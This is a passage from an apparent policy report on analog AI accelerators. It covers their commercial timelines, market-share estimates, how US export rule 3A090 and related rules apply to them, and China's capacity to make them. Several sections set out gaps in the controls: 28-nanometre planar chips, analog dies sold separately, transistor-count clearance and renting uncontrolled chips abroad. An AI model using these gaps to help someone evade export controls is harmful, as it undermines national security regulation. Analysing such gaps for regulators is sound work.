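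Mythic's claims have grown faster. The company says its current architecture achieves 120 TOPS per watt and that one multiply-accumulate takes 17 femtojoules. Two operations for 17 femtojoules is 118 TOPS per watt, so the 120 TOPS figure leaves almost no energy for anything except multiply-accumulates. Mythic also cites internal benchmarks in which its processors generate up to 750 times as many tokens per second per watt as Nvidia's best GPUs on trillion-parameter models. Holding such a model would take more than ten thousand of the chips Mythic sells today, since its largest 2021 card held 1.28 billion weights on 16 chips.

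Mythic bought Videantis in January 2026, according to Mythic's *Accelerate AI Innovation Today*, but announced the deal only in May. The two companies discussed their "partnership" in a November 2026 interview, months after the acquisition. Ozcelik told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that Mythic made the acquisition because its analog chip is "a matrix multiplier at the moment", which covers 95% of the problem, and something else has to handle the remaining 5% without wasting energy.

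That 5% could keep Mythic from reaching the hundredfold saving it claims. If it also accounts for 5% of a GPU's energy, Amdahl's law limits the improvement to a factor of 20 unless the digital part is more efficient than a GPU too. To reach 100, the digital part would have to be more than five times as efficient as a GPU. Mythic (2026) says in its announcement of the deal that the Videantis design will handle attention, among other tasks, so a large language model would test Mythic's claim hardest in the digital part.

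Mythic's second-generation processor, the Vanguard M2, is due in 2027, six years after the company said it was preparing for mass production and developing its next hardware. In 2021 Mythic already had working silicon, experienced investors and a product, which is more than several of its current rivals have now. Their roadmaps could also slip, though it would be unfair to treat every analog company's roadmap as six years late.

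### How long earlier hardware took

Of the precedents, phase-change memory took the longest to reach volume production. Stanford Ovshinsky described the switching effect in 1968, and in 1970 an article co-written by Intel's Gordon Moore presented a 256-bit memory based on it. Samsung did not announce volume production of a phase-change chip until 2009. For most of that time, flash and ordinary memory were improving so quickly that few customers needed an alternative.

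Intel and Micron, two of the world's largest processor and memory makers, then tried to sell a related memory at scale. In July 2015 they announced 3D XPoint, which they promised would be up to a thousand times faster than flash. Intel avoided calling it phase-change memory, but outside engineers who took it apart found that it was. The first products, sold as Optane, came out two years later, in 2017. They worked but were much slower than promised, and sales never grew enough to bring the price down. Micron left in 2021, and in 2022 Intel wound down the business and wrote off $559 million of inventory.

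Embedded RRAM, which stores a small amount of data on the same chip as a processor, did better. Researchers presented a 64-bit RRAM array in 2002, and Panasonic began mass-producing a microcontroller with RRAM in 2013. In 2022, Infineon and TSMC announced that they would bring RRAM to 28-nanometre automotive chips. These chips use RRAM for digital storage, where a cell only has to be clearly on or off. A cell that stores an analog weight needs many distinguishable levels, so analog RRAM could take longer to reach mass production.

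Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is the best precedent for the later stages. Google put the first version into its data centres in 2015, for inference only. A second version, which could also train models, followed in 2017. Google trained BERT, then a leading language model, on TPUs in 2018, and PaLM, one of the largest training runs up to that point, in 2022. Anthropic now does nearly all of its pre-training on TPUs, according to Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis in an interview summarised by 龙 (*SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场*).

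| Technology | Transition | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Phase-change memory | Small array to volume | About 39 |
| 3D XPoint | Announcement to product | 2 |
| 3D XPoint | Product to cancellation | 5 |
| Embedded RRAM | Small array to first mass-produced chip | 11 |
| TPU | Data-centre inference to a chip that can train | 2 |
| TPU | Data-centre inference to training at the frontier | 7 |
| Nvidia H100 | First shipments to 422,000 chips a quarter | 1¼ |

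The H100 figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Its *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that Nvidia shipped about 6,100 of the chips in the third quarter of 2022. The H100 is a precedent for how fast production can grow once customers already want a chip and have the software for it, but no analog company is in that position. Epoch AI also found that even new number formats within digital chips took three to four years to become widespread.

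The TPU is also a generous comparison, because Google was its own customer, wrote its own software, designed models to suit the chip and used standard digital manufacturing. An analog start-up has to persuade someone else to do most of this. Apart from 3D XPoint, the table lists only technologies that succeeded. A fairer list would include failures such as Rain AI, a neuromorphic chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman. OpenAI had committed to buying $51 million of its hardware, but Smolaks (2025), in *Emerging tech*, reports that the hardware never appeared and that Rain failed to raise the $150 million it needed.

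### How many chips would have to ship

An analog maker also has to catch up with a fast-growing market. Josh You of Epoch AI reported in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, or grown 2.5-fold a year. A company that only doubled its output every year would lose market share.

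To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, which is 1,979 TOPS. Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the fourth quarter of 2025, or 65.5% of the total, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. The total was therefore about 4.5 million. It covers only the five largest designers, but they supply most of the world's AI computing power.

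The number of analog chips needed for a given share is

*N* = *s* × *S* × 1,979 / *T*

where *s* is the share, *S* is the quarterly supply in H100-equivalents and *T* is the speed of one analog chip in TOPS. A chip as fast as the EN100's rated 200 TOPS is about a tenth of an H100. For 1% of the supply in late 2025, the formula gives 0.01 × 4.5 million × 1,979 / 200, or about 450,000 chips in one quarter. The later rows assume that supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year.

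| Fourth quarter of | New supply, H100-equivalents | 200-TOPS chips for 1% | 200-TOPS chips for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 450,000 | 4.5 million |
| 2026 | 11 million | 1.1 million | 11 million |
| 2028 | 71 million | 7 million | 70 million |
| 2030 | 440 million | 44 million | 440 million |

With Mythic's 25-TOPS chip, every number in the last two columns would be eight times higher. The 2030 row is an extrapolation and probably too high, because growth at that rate would run into limits on money, factories and electricity. If growth slowed to 50% a year after 2026, matching 1% of the supply in late 2030 would take about 5.7 million analog chips. Better analog chips would also reduce the number needed.

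Peak speed overstates what an analog card like the EN100 can do. The H100 reads its memory at 3,350 gigabytes per second and the EN100 laptop card at 68, so matching one H100 at writing text for a single user takes about 49 cards, compared with ten when matching peak speed. Measured by memory speed, a 1% share would need about five times as many cards as the table shows.

The growth rate an analog maker would need is easier to compare with the precedents. Suppose analog chips start at 0.01% of new supply (about 11,000 EN100-class chips a quarter in late 2026) and total supply keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. If analog shipments grow tenfold a year, their share grows fourfold a year, so reaching 1% takes ln(100)/ln(4), or 3.3 years.

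| Annual growth of analog shipments | Years from 0.01% to 1% | Years from 0.01% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 38 |
| 5-fold | 6.6 | 10 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 5 |
| 30-fold | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The H100's growth over its first five quarters was equivalent to about thirtyfold a year, but no chip could sustain that rate for long. Fivefold to tenfold growth over several years would be an extraordinary success for a new company.

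A small share of the world's supply could still matter a lot to one country. China has received about 10% of global AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. If analog chips made up 1% of new world supply and all went to Chinese buyers, they would be about a tenth of China's new supply. That 1% would also have equalled a third of the 132,000 H100-equivalents Huawei shipped in the last quarter of 2025. So a regulator concerned with export controls should start paying attention to analog chips well before they reach 1% of new world supply.

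### What could change the pace

AI itself could shorten the timeline, because AI systems can already help lay out circuits and could write the compilers and libraries that a new chip needs. The effect on hardware is limited, though, because a factory takes months to make each version of a chip, and engineers then have to measure how its cells drift and wear out. If design and software take 12 of the 24 months needed for a new generation, manufacturing 6 and testing 6, an AI that did the first part in one month would reduce the total to 13 months, which would make a large difference over a decade. AI would also speed up the design of digital chips.

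This help may matter most for software. Patel notes that DeepSeek's models, whose layers are shaped to suit Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, run badly on TPUs, even though the TPU is an excellent chip. An analog chip differs from a GPU much more than a TPU does, and a developer may have to retrain a model to tolerate its errors. If AI agents could cheaply adapt every new model to analog chips, one of the main reasons to stay with Nvidia would weaken.

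Energy savings are a weaker reason to buy analog chips than analog companies suggest, at least while power is available. An H100 costs about $25,000 and draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips do. Running one for four years therefore takes about 49,000 kilowatt-hours, which costs $3,900 at 8 cents each. Even an analog replacement that used no electricity would save its buyer only 16% of the GPU's price. Efficiency is worth far more where an operator cannot get a larger grid connection, because efficient chips would let it sell more tokens from the same site. GPU shortages could also help analog hardware, because customers who cannot buy enough GPUs may try something unfamiliar. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply.

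State funding has so far mostly paid for research machines. The European Union spent €600 million over ten years on the Human Brain Project, which, according to Smolaks, produced two neuromorphic systems, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS. China included brain-inspired AI in a 15-year programme that began in 2016. Neither programme has produced a rival to the GPU, but governments could do more by guaranteeing purchases, especially in a country that cannot import the best GPUs. Buyers there would choose between an imperfect analog chip and a scarce domestic digital one, so analog chips could sell without outperforming Nvidia's.

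Yield, the proportion of manufactured parts that work, becomes harder to maintain as systems grow. Mythic plans a platform of up to 1,024 chiplets, small dies that work together as one processor. If each chiplet had a 0.1% chance of being faulty, only 36% of the largest systems would have no faulty chiplets. Designers can include spares, as memory makers do, but analog cells can also be slightly wrong without failing, which is harder to detect.

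Digital progress is the most serious obstacle to analog hardware. Patel estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell generation improved on Hopper about thirtyfold in the best deployments. A start-up that chose its performance target in the Hopper years would have had to make up most of that gain before it finished its chip. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as fast as its raw 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6-fold. Digital hardware is therefore improving fastest at inference, the work that suits analog chips best.

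A better chip may not reach the market. IBM's NorthPole, a digital chip that keeps its memory next to its processors, had lower latency and higher efficiency than an H100 on small language models, despite using an older manufacturing process. Smolaks reports that IBM has no plans to commercialise it.

### Published roadmaps and the interests behind them

| Source | Forecast or plan | Interest |
|---|---|---|
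| Mythic | M2 processor in 2027, larger chiplet systems later | Sells the chips and raises money on the roadmap |
| Honda and Mythic | Vehicle tests in the late 2020s, production in the early 2030s | Honda is an investor as well as a potential customer |
| Gopalakrishnan of EnCharge | Analog training as a task for the ten years to 2035 | Sells analog chips and was advising on research priorities |
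| Smolaks of the Uptime Institute | Wide deployment of neuromorphic computing between 2030 and 2040 | Works for a firm that advises data-centre operators and sells no chips |

The Honda dates come from Converge Digest's *Honda and Mythic to Co-Develop Analog AI SoC*. In its own announcement, Mythic (2026) says only that the chip is meant to be deployed by the late 2020s or early 2030s, which could lead a reader to expect cars on sale several years before the Honda dates. Honda told WardsAuto that the project is research and development on next-generation technology, separate from the chip it is developing with Renesas. A carmaker can fund such a project cheaply without planning its next models around it.

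Honda and Mythic are aiming for more than 100,000 TOPS per car. If that figure is for 8-bit operations, each car would equal about 50 H100s, and 900 cars would have as much peak computing power as 1% of the world's new supply in late 2025. Reaching the target today would take 4,000 of Mythic's 25-TOPS chips per car, so it is more an ambition than a forecast. Even so, "edge" hardware could become powerful enough to concern regulators.

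Gopalakrishnan's slides deserve more weight on training than Mythic's claims do on data centres, because they go against the company's interest. EnCharge would benefit if people believed that analog training was close, yet Gopalakrishnan, its chief technology officer, lists it among problems for the next decade. Smolaks has the least to gain from optimism, but his forecast supports a date in the 2030s only loosely, because it covers digital spiking chips as well as analog ones and he also calls commercial success "remote and uncertain".

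### Ranges for three uses

The ranges below assume that analog chips succeed commercially in each use. Success is likely in edge inference. It is perhaps as likely as not in data centres, given what happened to 3D XPoint, Rain and NorthPole, and less likely than not in frontier training.

| Use | What would count | Earliest plausible date | Likely range if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge inference | Ten million analog chips a year running vision or small language models | 2028 | 2029–2033 |
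| Data-centre inference | 1% of the world's new AI computing power | 2030 | 2032–2038 |
| Frontier training | A leading model that does most of its training operations on analog arrays | 2034 | 2038 or later |

Edge inference comes first because the products exist, the models fit on the chips and some customers care more about battery life than about software. The main uncertainty is whether Mythic, TetraMem or EnCharge can reach volume production within two to five years of releasing their next chips. Honda's schedule supports the later end of the range.

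Suppose the first analog product suitable for data centres reaches 0.01% of new supply in late 2028, about a year after the M2. Analog chips would reach 1% in early 2032 if their share grew tenfold a year, or in mid-2035 if it grew fivefold. A delay of two or three years, like the one Mythic has already had, would extend the range to 2038. Reaching 10% would take another two to three years at the same growth rates. In China, or any country with few GPUs, analog chips could reach 1% of local supply several years earlier.

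Frontier training has the most stages left, because no analog chip yet does all the steps of training at a useful scale. If one appeared in 2030, entered data centres in 2032, and then took seven years to train a frontier model, as the TPU did, the first such model would come in 2039. The earliest date, 2034, assumes AI-assisted research cuts those seven years to two. The earlier data-centre dates would apply to generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

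## Deciding whether export controls cover an analog chip

An analog company needs to know where it may sell its chip as soon as the first unit ships, long before analog hardware matters in data centres. In the United States, this depends first on how the chip is classified. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, publishes a list of controlled goods, and exporters match each product to an entry. Whether an exporter needs a licence then depends on the entry, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so classifying the chip usually determines how the machine is classified too.

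### The 2022 entry named analog hardware

The first version of 3A090, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), explicitly covered analog chips. It applied to any chip that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting traffic to ordinary working memory, and that scored at least 4,800. A digital processor's score was its speed in TOPS times the number of bits in each operation. For "analog, multi-value, or multi-level" units, the score was TOPS times 8, whatever their precision. A technical note gave examples of these units, including ones that use memristors, photonics, analog memory or spikes. If a chip had both digital and analog units, the exporter added their scores.

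The fixed bit length of 8 spared exporters from deciding how many bits an approximate analog result has, but they could still count a chip's operations in two ways. Under the technical note, a unit that computes an output from *N* inputs performs 2*N* − 1 operations, and each stored weight counts as an input. A crossbar column with 512 rows has 512 inputs and 512 weights, so *N* is 1,024 and the column performs 2,047 operations. The industry would count 512 multiply-accumulates as 1,024 operations. The analog limit of 600 TOPS (4,800 divided by 8) under the note's count therefore corresponds to about 300 TOPS on a data sheet. But another note made the maker's highest advertised figure the default, and makers advertise the industry count. An exporter could therefore arrive at two scores for the same chip, one about twice the other.

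Few analog chips would have met the 600-gigabyte-per-second condition. It suited GPUs, which exchange large amounts of data during training, and Nvidia's A100 met it exactly. A chip that keeps its weights in its own cells exchanges far less data, about 4 kilobytes in and 4 kilobytes out per token for a typical 8-billion-parameter model. Such a chip would need 600 gigabytes per second only if it processed more than 70 million tokens per second. EnCharge's EN100 would not have qualified, because its laptop card's slot carries at most about 32 gigabytes per second, counting both directions.

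### What BIS changed in October 2023

A year later, BIS had learned that some chips below the limits could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) rewrote the entry, dropping the 600-gigabyte condition, the analog clause and the note that listed memristors. The new 3A090 covers integrated circuits with "one or more digital processing units" that reach certain levels of total processing performance (TPP), in some cases combined with a certain performance density:

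TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP / applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulates per second, so 2 × MacTOPS is the usual TOPS figure. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The applicable die area, in square millimetres, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors (raised ones, such as FinFETs), which chipmakers use at about 16 nanometres and below.

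| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

An Nvidia H100 reaches 1,979 TOPS with 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,832, more than three times the highest limit. Paragraph b covers weaker chips. The 2023 rule let exporters ship these to China if they notified BIS and BIS did not object within 25 days.

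BIS explained why it changed the formula, but not why it dropped the analog clause. Exporters had complained that the word "operations" had no consistent meaning in the industry. BIS agreed and worked with its technical advisory committee on a simpler measure that matches data sheets. Neither its replies to comments on 3A090 nor its description of the new entry mentions analog circuits. The most likely explanation is that BIS dropped the clause along with the counting method it depended on. BIS also wrote that the new paragraphs together expand the control, which suggests that it did not intend to exempt a whole class of hardware.

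This explanatory text is weak evidence, though. In one reply, BIS says it kept the data-transfer condition in 3A090, but the entry it printed has no such condition. If the drafters could lose track of a condition that applied to every chip, they could also have removed the analog clause without considering the consequences.

### Whether the analog array counts

The case for counting the array starts with the digital processors that practically every analog AI chip also has. IBM's HERMES has digital units beside its crossbars, MEGATRON has digital cores, and Mythic's next processor has a whole digital die. Such chips therefore have "one or more digital processing units". The exporter then adds up TPP over "all processing units on the integrated circuit", a phrase that omits the word "digital". Because this total describes the whole chip rather than one unit on it, the thresholds must apply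 to the chip. MacTOPS also measures the calculation that a crossbar performs, *D* = *A* × *B* + *C*.

A note to the entry also lists "in-memory processors" among the chips it covers, but this does not by itself show that the entry covers analog chips. The 2022 version used the same term alongside a separate clause for analog units, and the term also describes digital in-memory chips such as Samsung's HBM-PIM.

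The drafting history supports leaving the analog array out of 3A090. In 2022 BIS put digital and analog units in separate paragraphs, and in 2023 it kept only the digital ones. In the same 2023 notice, BIS revised a broader entry, 3A991.p, which covers any otherwise unlisted integrated circuit that reaches 8 TOPS and does not mention digital units. If 3A090 also covered the array, the word "digital" there would have almost no effect.

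The array probably counts if the chip also has real digital processors, because the definition of TPP makes little sense if the array is left out. But an exporter could defend the opposite view in good faith, so it would be hard to punish one who shipped without a licence. A company that wants certainty can ask BIS for a formal classification, though the answer would apply only to its own product.

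An analog die sold separately would escape the controls on either view, provided it contains no digital processing unit. A buyer could package it with a digital die from another supplier to make a complete processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes a similar risk with digital chips, where customers order dies below the limits and have another company package them into products that exceed those limits.

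### How many bits an analog multiplication has

Even if the array counts, the exporter needs a bit length to calculate the TPP. A digital multiplier is designed for a particular bit length, but a memristive crossbar multiplies a voltage by a conductance, and neither has bits. The exporter could use the number of bits that the digital-to-analog converter receives, the number that the cells are meant to store, or the precision that remains after noise. In the main MEGATRON test, the first two were 8 and the last was about 4, so using the last would roughly halve the TPP.

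Charge-domain chips such as EnCharge's have the opposite problem, because their cells do multiply individual bits, and each 8-bit multiplication requires 64 of these single-bit products. TPP is proportional to bit length, but the number of single-bit products grows with the square of bit length, so counting them separately gives a TPP eight times higher than counting whole 8-bit multiplications. When a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter has to use the one that gives the highest TPP.

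The table shows what this does to the EN100, which EnCharge rates at more than 200 TOPS without stating the number format.

| Method | TOPS | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rating is for 4-bit numbers | 200 | 4 | 800 |
| The rating is for 8-bit numbers | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| The rating is for 8-bit numbers, but the exporter counts single-bit products | 12,800 | 1 | 12,800 |
| The 2022 method, counting weights as inputs | About 400 | 8 | About 3,200 |

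The score of 12,800 is an extreme result that would apply only if the chip could run 1-bit models at that speed, and BIS would probably prefer the advertised 8-bit figure. But the definition doesn't clearly exclude the 1-bit figure, which would put a laptop accelerator in the same paragraph of the export controls as an H100.

### Classifying the EN100

If the rating is 8-bit, the EN100 has a TPP of 1,600, the lowest threshold in the entry, so which thresholds it meets depends on its performance density. EnCharge uses a 16-nanometre process, so the chip has non-planar transistors and the full area of its logic die counts towards that calculation. Dividing 1,600 by 5.92, the performance density threshold for 3A090.a, gives 270 square millimetres, or a square about 16 millimetres on each side. If the die is no larger than that, the chip meets the thresholds of 3A090.a. If it is between 270 and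 500 square millimetres, the chip meets those of 3A090.b. A die of 270 square millimetres or less is more likely, because the chip has to share a card 22 millimetres wide with 32 gigabytes of memory.

However, 3A090 exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". EnCharge sells the EN100 for laptops and workstations, so the chip is exempt. If EnCharge began advertising the same chip for data centres, it would probably need a licence to send it to China.

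The workstation card has four of these chips and about 1,000 TOPS in total, but BIS applies the thresholds to each chip separately. Each chip has a TPP of about 2,000, which is below 4,800. If EnCharge put the four dies in one package, the package could count as a single integrated circuit with a TPP of about 8,000, and the exemption would no longer apply.

An exempt chip with more than 8 TOPS falls under 3A991.p instead. That entry requires a licence for exports to a few countries, such as Iran and North Korea, but not to China unless the buyer or the use triggers another control. Mythic's 25-TOPS chip, with a TPP of 200 at 8 bits, also falls under 3A991.p.

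### Chips from older factories

At 28 nanometres, chipmakers generally use planar (flat) transistors, so a chip made entirely at that node has an applicable die area of zero. Its performance density is its TPP divided by zero, which is undefined. The sensible reading is that the density tests do not apply, because if the density counted as infinite, every planar chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 would meet the density threshold, and BIS would have had no reason to exclude planar dies from the area. That leaves only the TPP limit of 4,800, so a planar chip can reach almost 600 TOPS at 8 bits without a licence, even if its maker sells it for data centres, while a small FinFET chip sold for the same use needs a licence from 200 TOPS.

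This gap matters more for analog chips than for digital ones, because digital chips made on old nodes use so much power. At the efficiencies simulated in *SMART-AIMC*, a 28-nanometre chip running at 600 TOPS would draw about 250 watts with digital multipliers and 36 with analog ones. Four of the analog chips would together exceed an H100's peak 8-bit speed on about 140 watts, plus the power needed for attention and other digital work. BIS introduced performance density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips into something as powerful as a restricted one.

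Packages that combine analog and digital dies give even stranger results. Suppose a 28-nanometre analog die provides 300 TOPS at 8 bits, and a 5-nanometre digital die of 50 square millimetres provides another 10. If the analog array counts, TPP is 310 × 8 = 2,480. The density is then 2,480 / 50, or about 50, which is more than eight times the limit in 3A090.a, because the analog die adds to the performance but not to the area. If only the digital die counts, TPP is 80 and the package falls far below every threshold. Even if the array counts, the package would escape the control if the digital die were also made at 28 nanometres, although that would make the chip worse.

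The table applies these rules to five chips as if their makers sold them for data centres. The last column assumes that the digital units are small.

| Chip | TPP with the array, at 8 bits | If the array counts | If only digital units count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic's 25-TOPS chip | 200 | Not covered | Not covered |
| HERMES in its fast mode, 14 nm | 505 | Not covered | Not covered |
| EN100, 16 nm | 1,600 | Covered if the die is 500 mm² or smaller | Not covered |
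| Hypothetical 28 nm chip, 500 TOPS | 4,000 | Not covered | Not covered |
| Hypothetical 28 nm chip, 700 TOPS | 5,600 | Covered | Not covered |

The dispute over "digital processing units" matters little for today's analog chips, because most are too slow to reach any threshold. It will matter once someone builds a large analog chip for data centres. The planar gap is the more immediate weakness, since it remains even if BIS decides that analog arrays count as digital processing units.

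### The entry since 2023

BIS has revised 3A090 several times since then. In December 2024 it introduced controls on high-bandwidth memory, now in paragraph c, and in January 2025 it amended paragraph a and added a note for foundries. By January 2026 the definition of TPP had moved from Technical Note 1 to Technical Note 2, so an exporter should use the current control list, not the 2023 notice. None of these revisions restored the analog clause. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) does not list it among the changes in the latest rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. As of December 2026, BIS still measures chips by TPP, and 3A090.a and b still define the chips they cover by their digital processing units.

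Unlike the rest of the entry, the January 2025 foundry rule starts from how a chip is made. BIS had found that foundries often can't verify what a customer's chip will do, because contracts may forbid them to analyse the design file, and the file may not reveal the performance anyway. But foundries know the manufacturing node and can find out the number of transistors. BIS therefore created a presumption for two groups of companies, which ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures for Front-End Fabricators* describes as the firms that create circuits on the wafer and the outside contractors that package and test the chips. When such a company handles a logic chip that has non-planar transistors or comes from a node of 16/14 nanometres or below, it must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centres.

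It can overcome the presumption if BIS has approved or authorised the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The November 2026 rule narrows the second option for some designers, depending on where they or their parent companies are headquartered.

The presumption covers some analog chips that the performance thresholds would miss. TetraMem's 12-nanometre MLX300 and the EN100 are both made on nodes within its range, so their foundries have to clear them before export, without anyone calculating a bit length. It does not cover a 28-nanometre analog die. For Mythic's next processor, the presumption would apply to the 5-nanometre digital die but not to the analog one.

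Transistor counts are also a poor guide to what a memristive chip can do. Memristive arrays often pair each memory cell with one transistor. A chip that stored 10 billion 4-bit weights, using two cells per weight to represent negative values, would need about 20 billion transistors for its cells. With modest supporting circuits, it could hold a complete 10-billion-parameter language model and still have fewer than 30 billion transistors. No current chip comes near that capacity, but a foundry that relied on the transistor count would clear such a chip.

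### Memory limits and remote access

The high-bandwidth-memory control applies to stacks of DRAM, the type of working memory that GPUs use, if they deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of their area. The control is a serious obstacle for digital chips, but a chip that keeps the whole model in its cells doesn't need such memory. A charge-domain chip would need it to write text much faster than EnCharge's EN100, which uses ordinary memory. The control would therefore hinder a Chinese company that copied EnCharge's approach much more than one that copied Mythic's.

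A chip covered by 3A090 can still be exported to China if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants a licence. BIS used to refuse by default. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it judges applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total DRAM bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The chip must be on sale in the United States, shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half of those to American users, and an independent American laboratory must confirm the specifications.

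Every chip in the table above is far below the TPP limit, and the bandwidth limit barely applies to a chip that stores its own weights. Suppose an analog chip holds 10 billion 4-bit weights, or 5 gigabytes, and generates 1,500 tokens per second for one user. A digital chip would have to read 7,500 gigabytes per second from DRAM to match that speed, which is over the limit. The analog chip's DRAM bandwidth could be near zero. The laboratory test might at least force a decision about which bit length to use for an analog chip, because someone would have to certify its TPP.

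The November 2026 rule closes a different route around the controls, renting chips abroad. According to an alert by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent chips abroad that it could not import. Exporters now need a licence if they know that controlled chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit also applies to the combined total of linked data centres, and to chips whose owner starts renting them to such customers after export.

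The limit of 12 million TPP is equal to about 758 H100s or 7,500 EN100s. However, EN100s would not trigger the rule, because it applies only to chips that BIS already controls under 3A090 and related entries. A data centre could therefore rent out 100,000 EN100s to a Chinese company without reaching the limit, even though their combined 160 million TPP is nominally equal to about 10,000 H100s.

The same dependence affects the rule on foreign subsidiaries. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced computing items to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, wherever the buyer is. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) dates this requirement to November 2023. The requirement stops a Chinese firm from buying H100s through an office in another country, but not from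 buying chips that fall outside the controlled entries.

### Controls on buyers and uses

BIS can avoid the classification problem by restricting named buyers. It can require a licence to supply companies on its Entity List with anything subject to American export rules, from a GPU to a sensor chip. Companies designated "footnote 4" also face restrictions on foreign-made goods produced with American technology, which include most chips from advanced foundries. BIS gave this designation to 28 Chinese organisations in October 2022, including several that build supercomputers. A year later it added two Chinese AI chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains that foundries need a licence to send chips to these companies or anyone acting for them.

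If BIS gave Anatrix, the maker of the AX100, the same designation, a foreign foundry that relied on American tools would need a licence to send Anatrix finished chips. Nobody would have to calculate a TPP or decide whether a matrix solver is a digital processing unit. This is the most dependable tool the United States has for controlling analog hardware today, but it covers only the companies on the list. BIS reports persistent efforts to get around the list through intermediaries and shell companies, and a new start-up isn't on it until someone notices the company and makes a case for listing it.

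End-use controls apply to what the buyer intends to do. Controls on weapons of mass destruction and on military uses in certain countries can cover an analog chip as easily as a GPU, although they generally depend on what the exporter knows. Other end-use controls depend on the type of chip because of how they define their terms. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system that reaches 100 petaflops with 64-bit numbers or 200 with 32-bit numbers within about 1,180 cubic metres (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). A building full of 8-bit analog arrays could serve millions of users without meeting that definition, because the arrays do hardly any 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

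The controls on helping China make advanced chips have a similar limit. They rely on a definition of "advanced-node" chips, which BIS revised in January 2025, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The definition covers logic chips with non-planar transistors or a node of 16/14 nanometres or below, so a Chinese production line for 28-nanometre analog chips would fall outside it. It also covers flash memory with 128 or more layers, so it might include a line for stacked analog flash.

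## Finding out who could manufacture analog chips at scale

A Chinese company that can get analog chips from a domestic factory does not need an American licence, regardless of how BIS classifies the chips. But besides memory cells, making an analog accelerator requires converters, digital processors, packaging, design software and working memory, and a shortage of any of these could delay production.

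### What an analog accelerator needs

Foundries place resistive (RRAM) and phase-change (PCM) cells in the wiring layers above a chip's transistors, so they can add the cells to an existing process. TetraMem says its RRAM needs "minimal additional process complexity" at TSMC, which made its 65- and 22-nanometre chips. TetraMem hopes to license the technology, so it has an incentive to say this, but the number of foundries working on RRAM supports the claim. Yole Group's *Emerging Non-Volatile Memory 2026* lists TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC and China's SMIC, among others. PCM comes mainly from STMicroelectronics. Charge-domain chips like EnCharge's need no special cells.

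The converters sit on the same die as the cells, so the same foundry makes both. The digital processors that handle attention can go on a separate die made on a newer node, as in Mythic's next processor, but then someone has to package the two dies together. Mature-node fabs make the silicon layers that link dies in advanced packages (Liang, 2026, *TSMC-GF deal moves mature nodes into AI packaging*).

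Design software is a weaker point for China. TetraMem (2026) used tools from the American company Synopsys to move to FinFET nodes. Huawei is trying to replace such tools, but *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Huawei has to start almost from scratch and lacks process models built on decades of manufacturing experience. Software for designing mature analog circuits is less of a problem, because Empyrean, China's best-known supplier of design software, is strongest in that area.

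| Part | Main suppliers | Do current American controls stop China from making or buying it? |
|---|---|---|
| RRAM or PCM cells | TSMC, GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC, STMicroelectronics | Not at 22 nm and above |
| Converters and simple control logic | The foundry that makes the cells | Not at 22 nm and above |
| Fast digital processors | TSMC, Samsung, and SMIC in limited numbers | Largely, because they need advanced nodes |
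| Packaging | Specialist companies in many countries, including China | Generally not for ordinary packages |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens, Empyrean | Only for the newest types of transistor |
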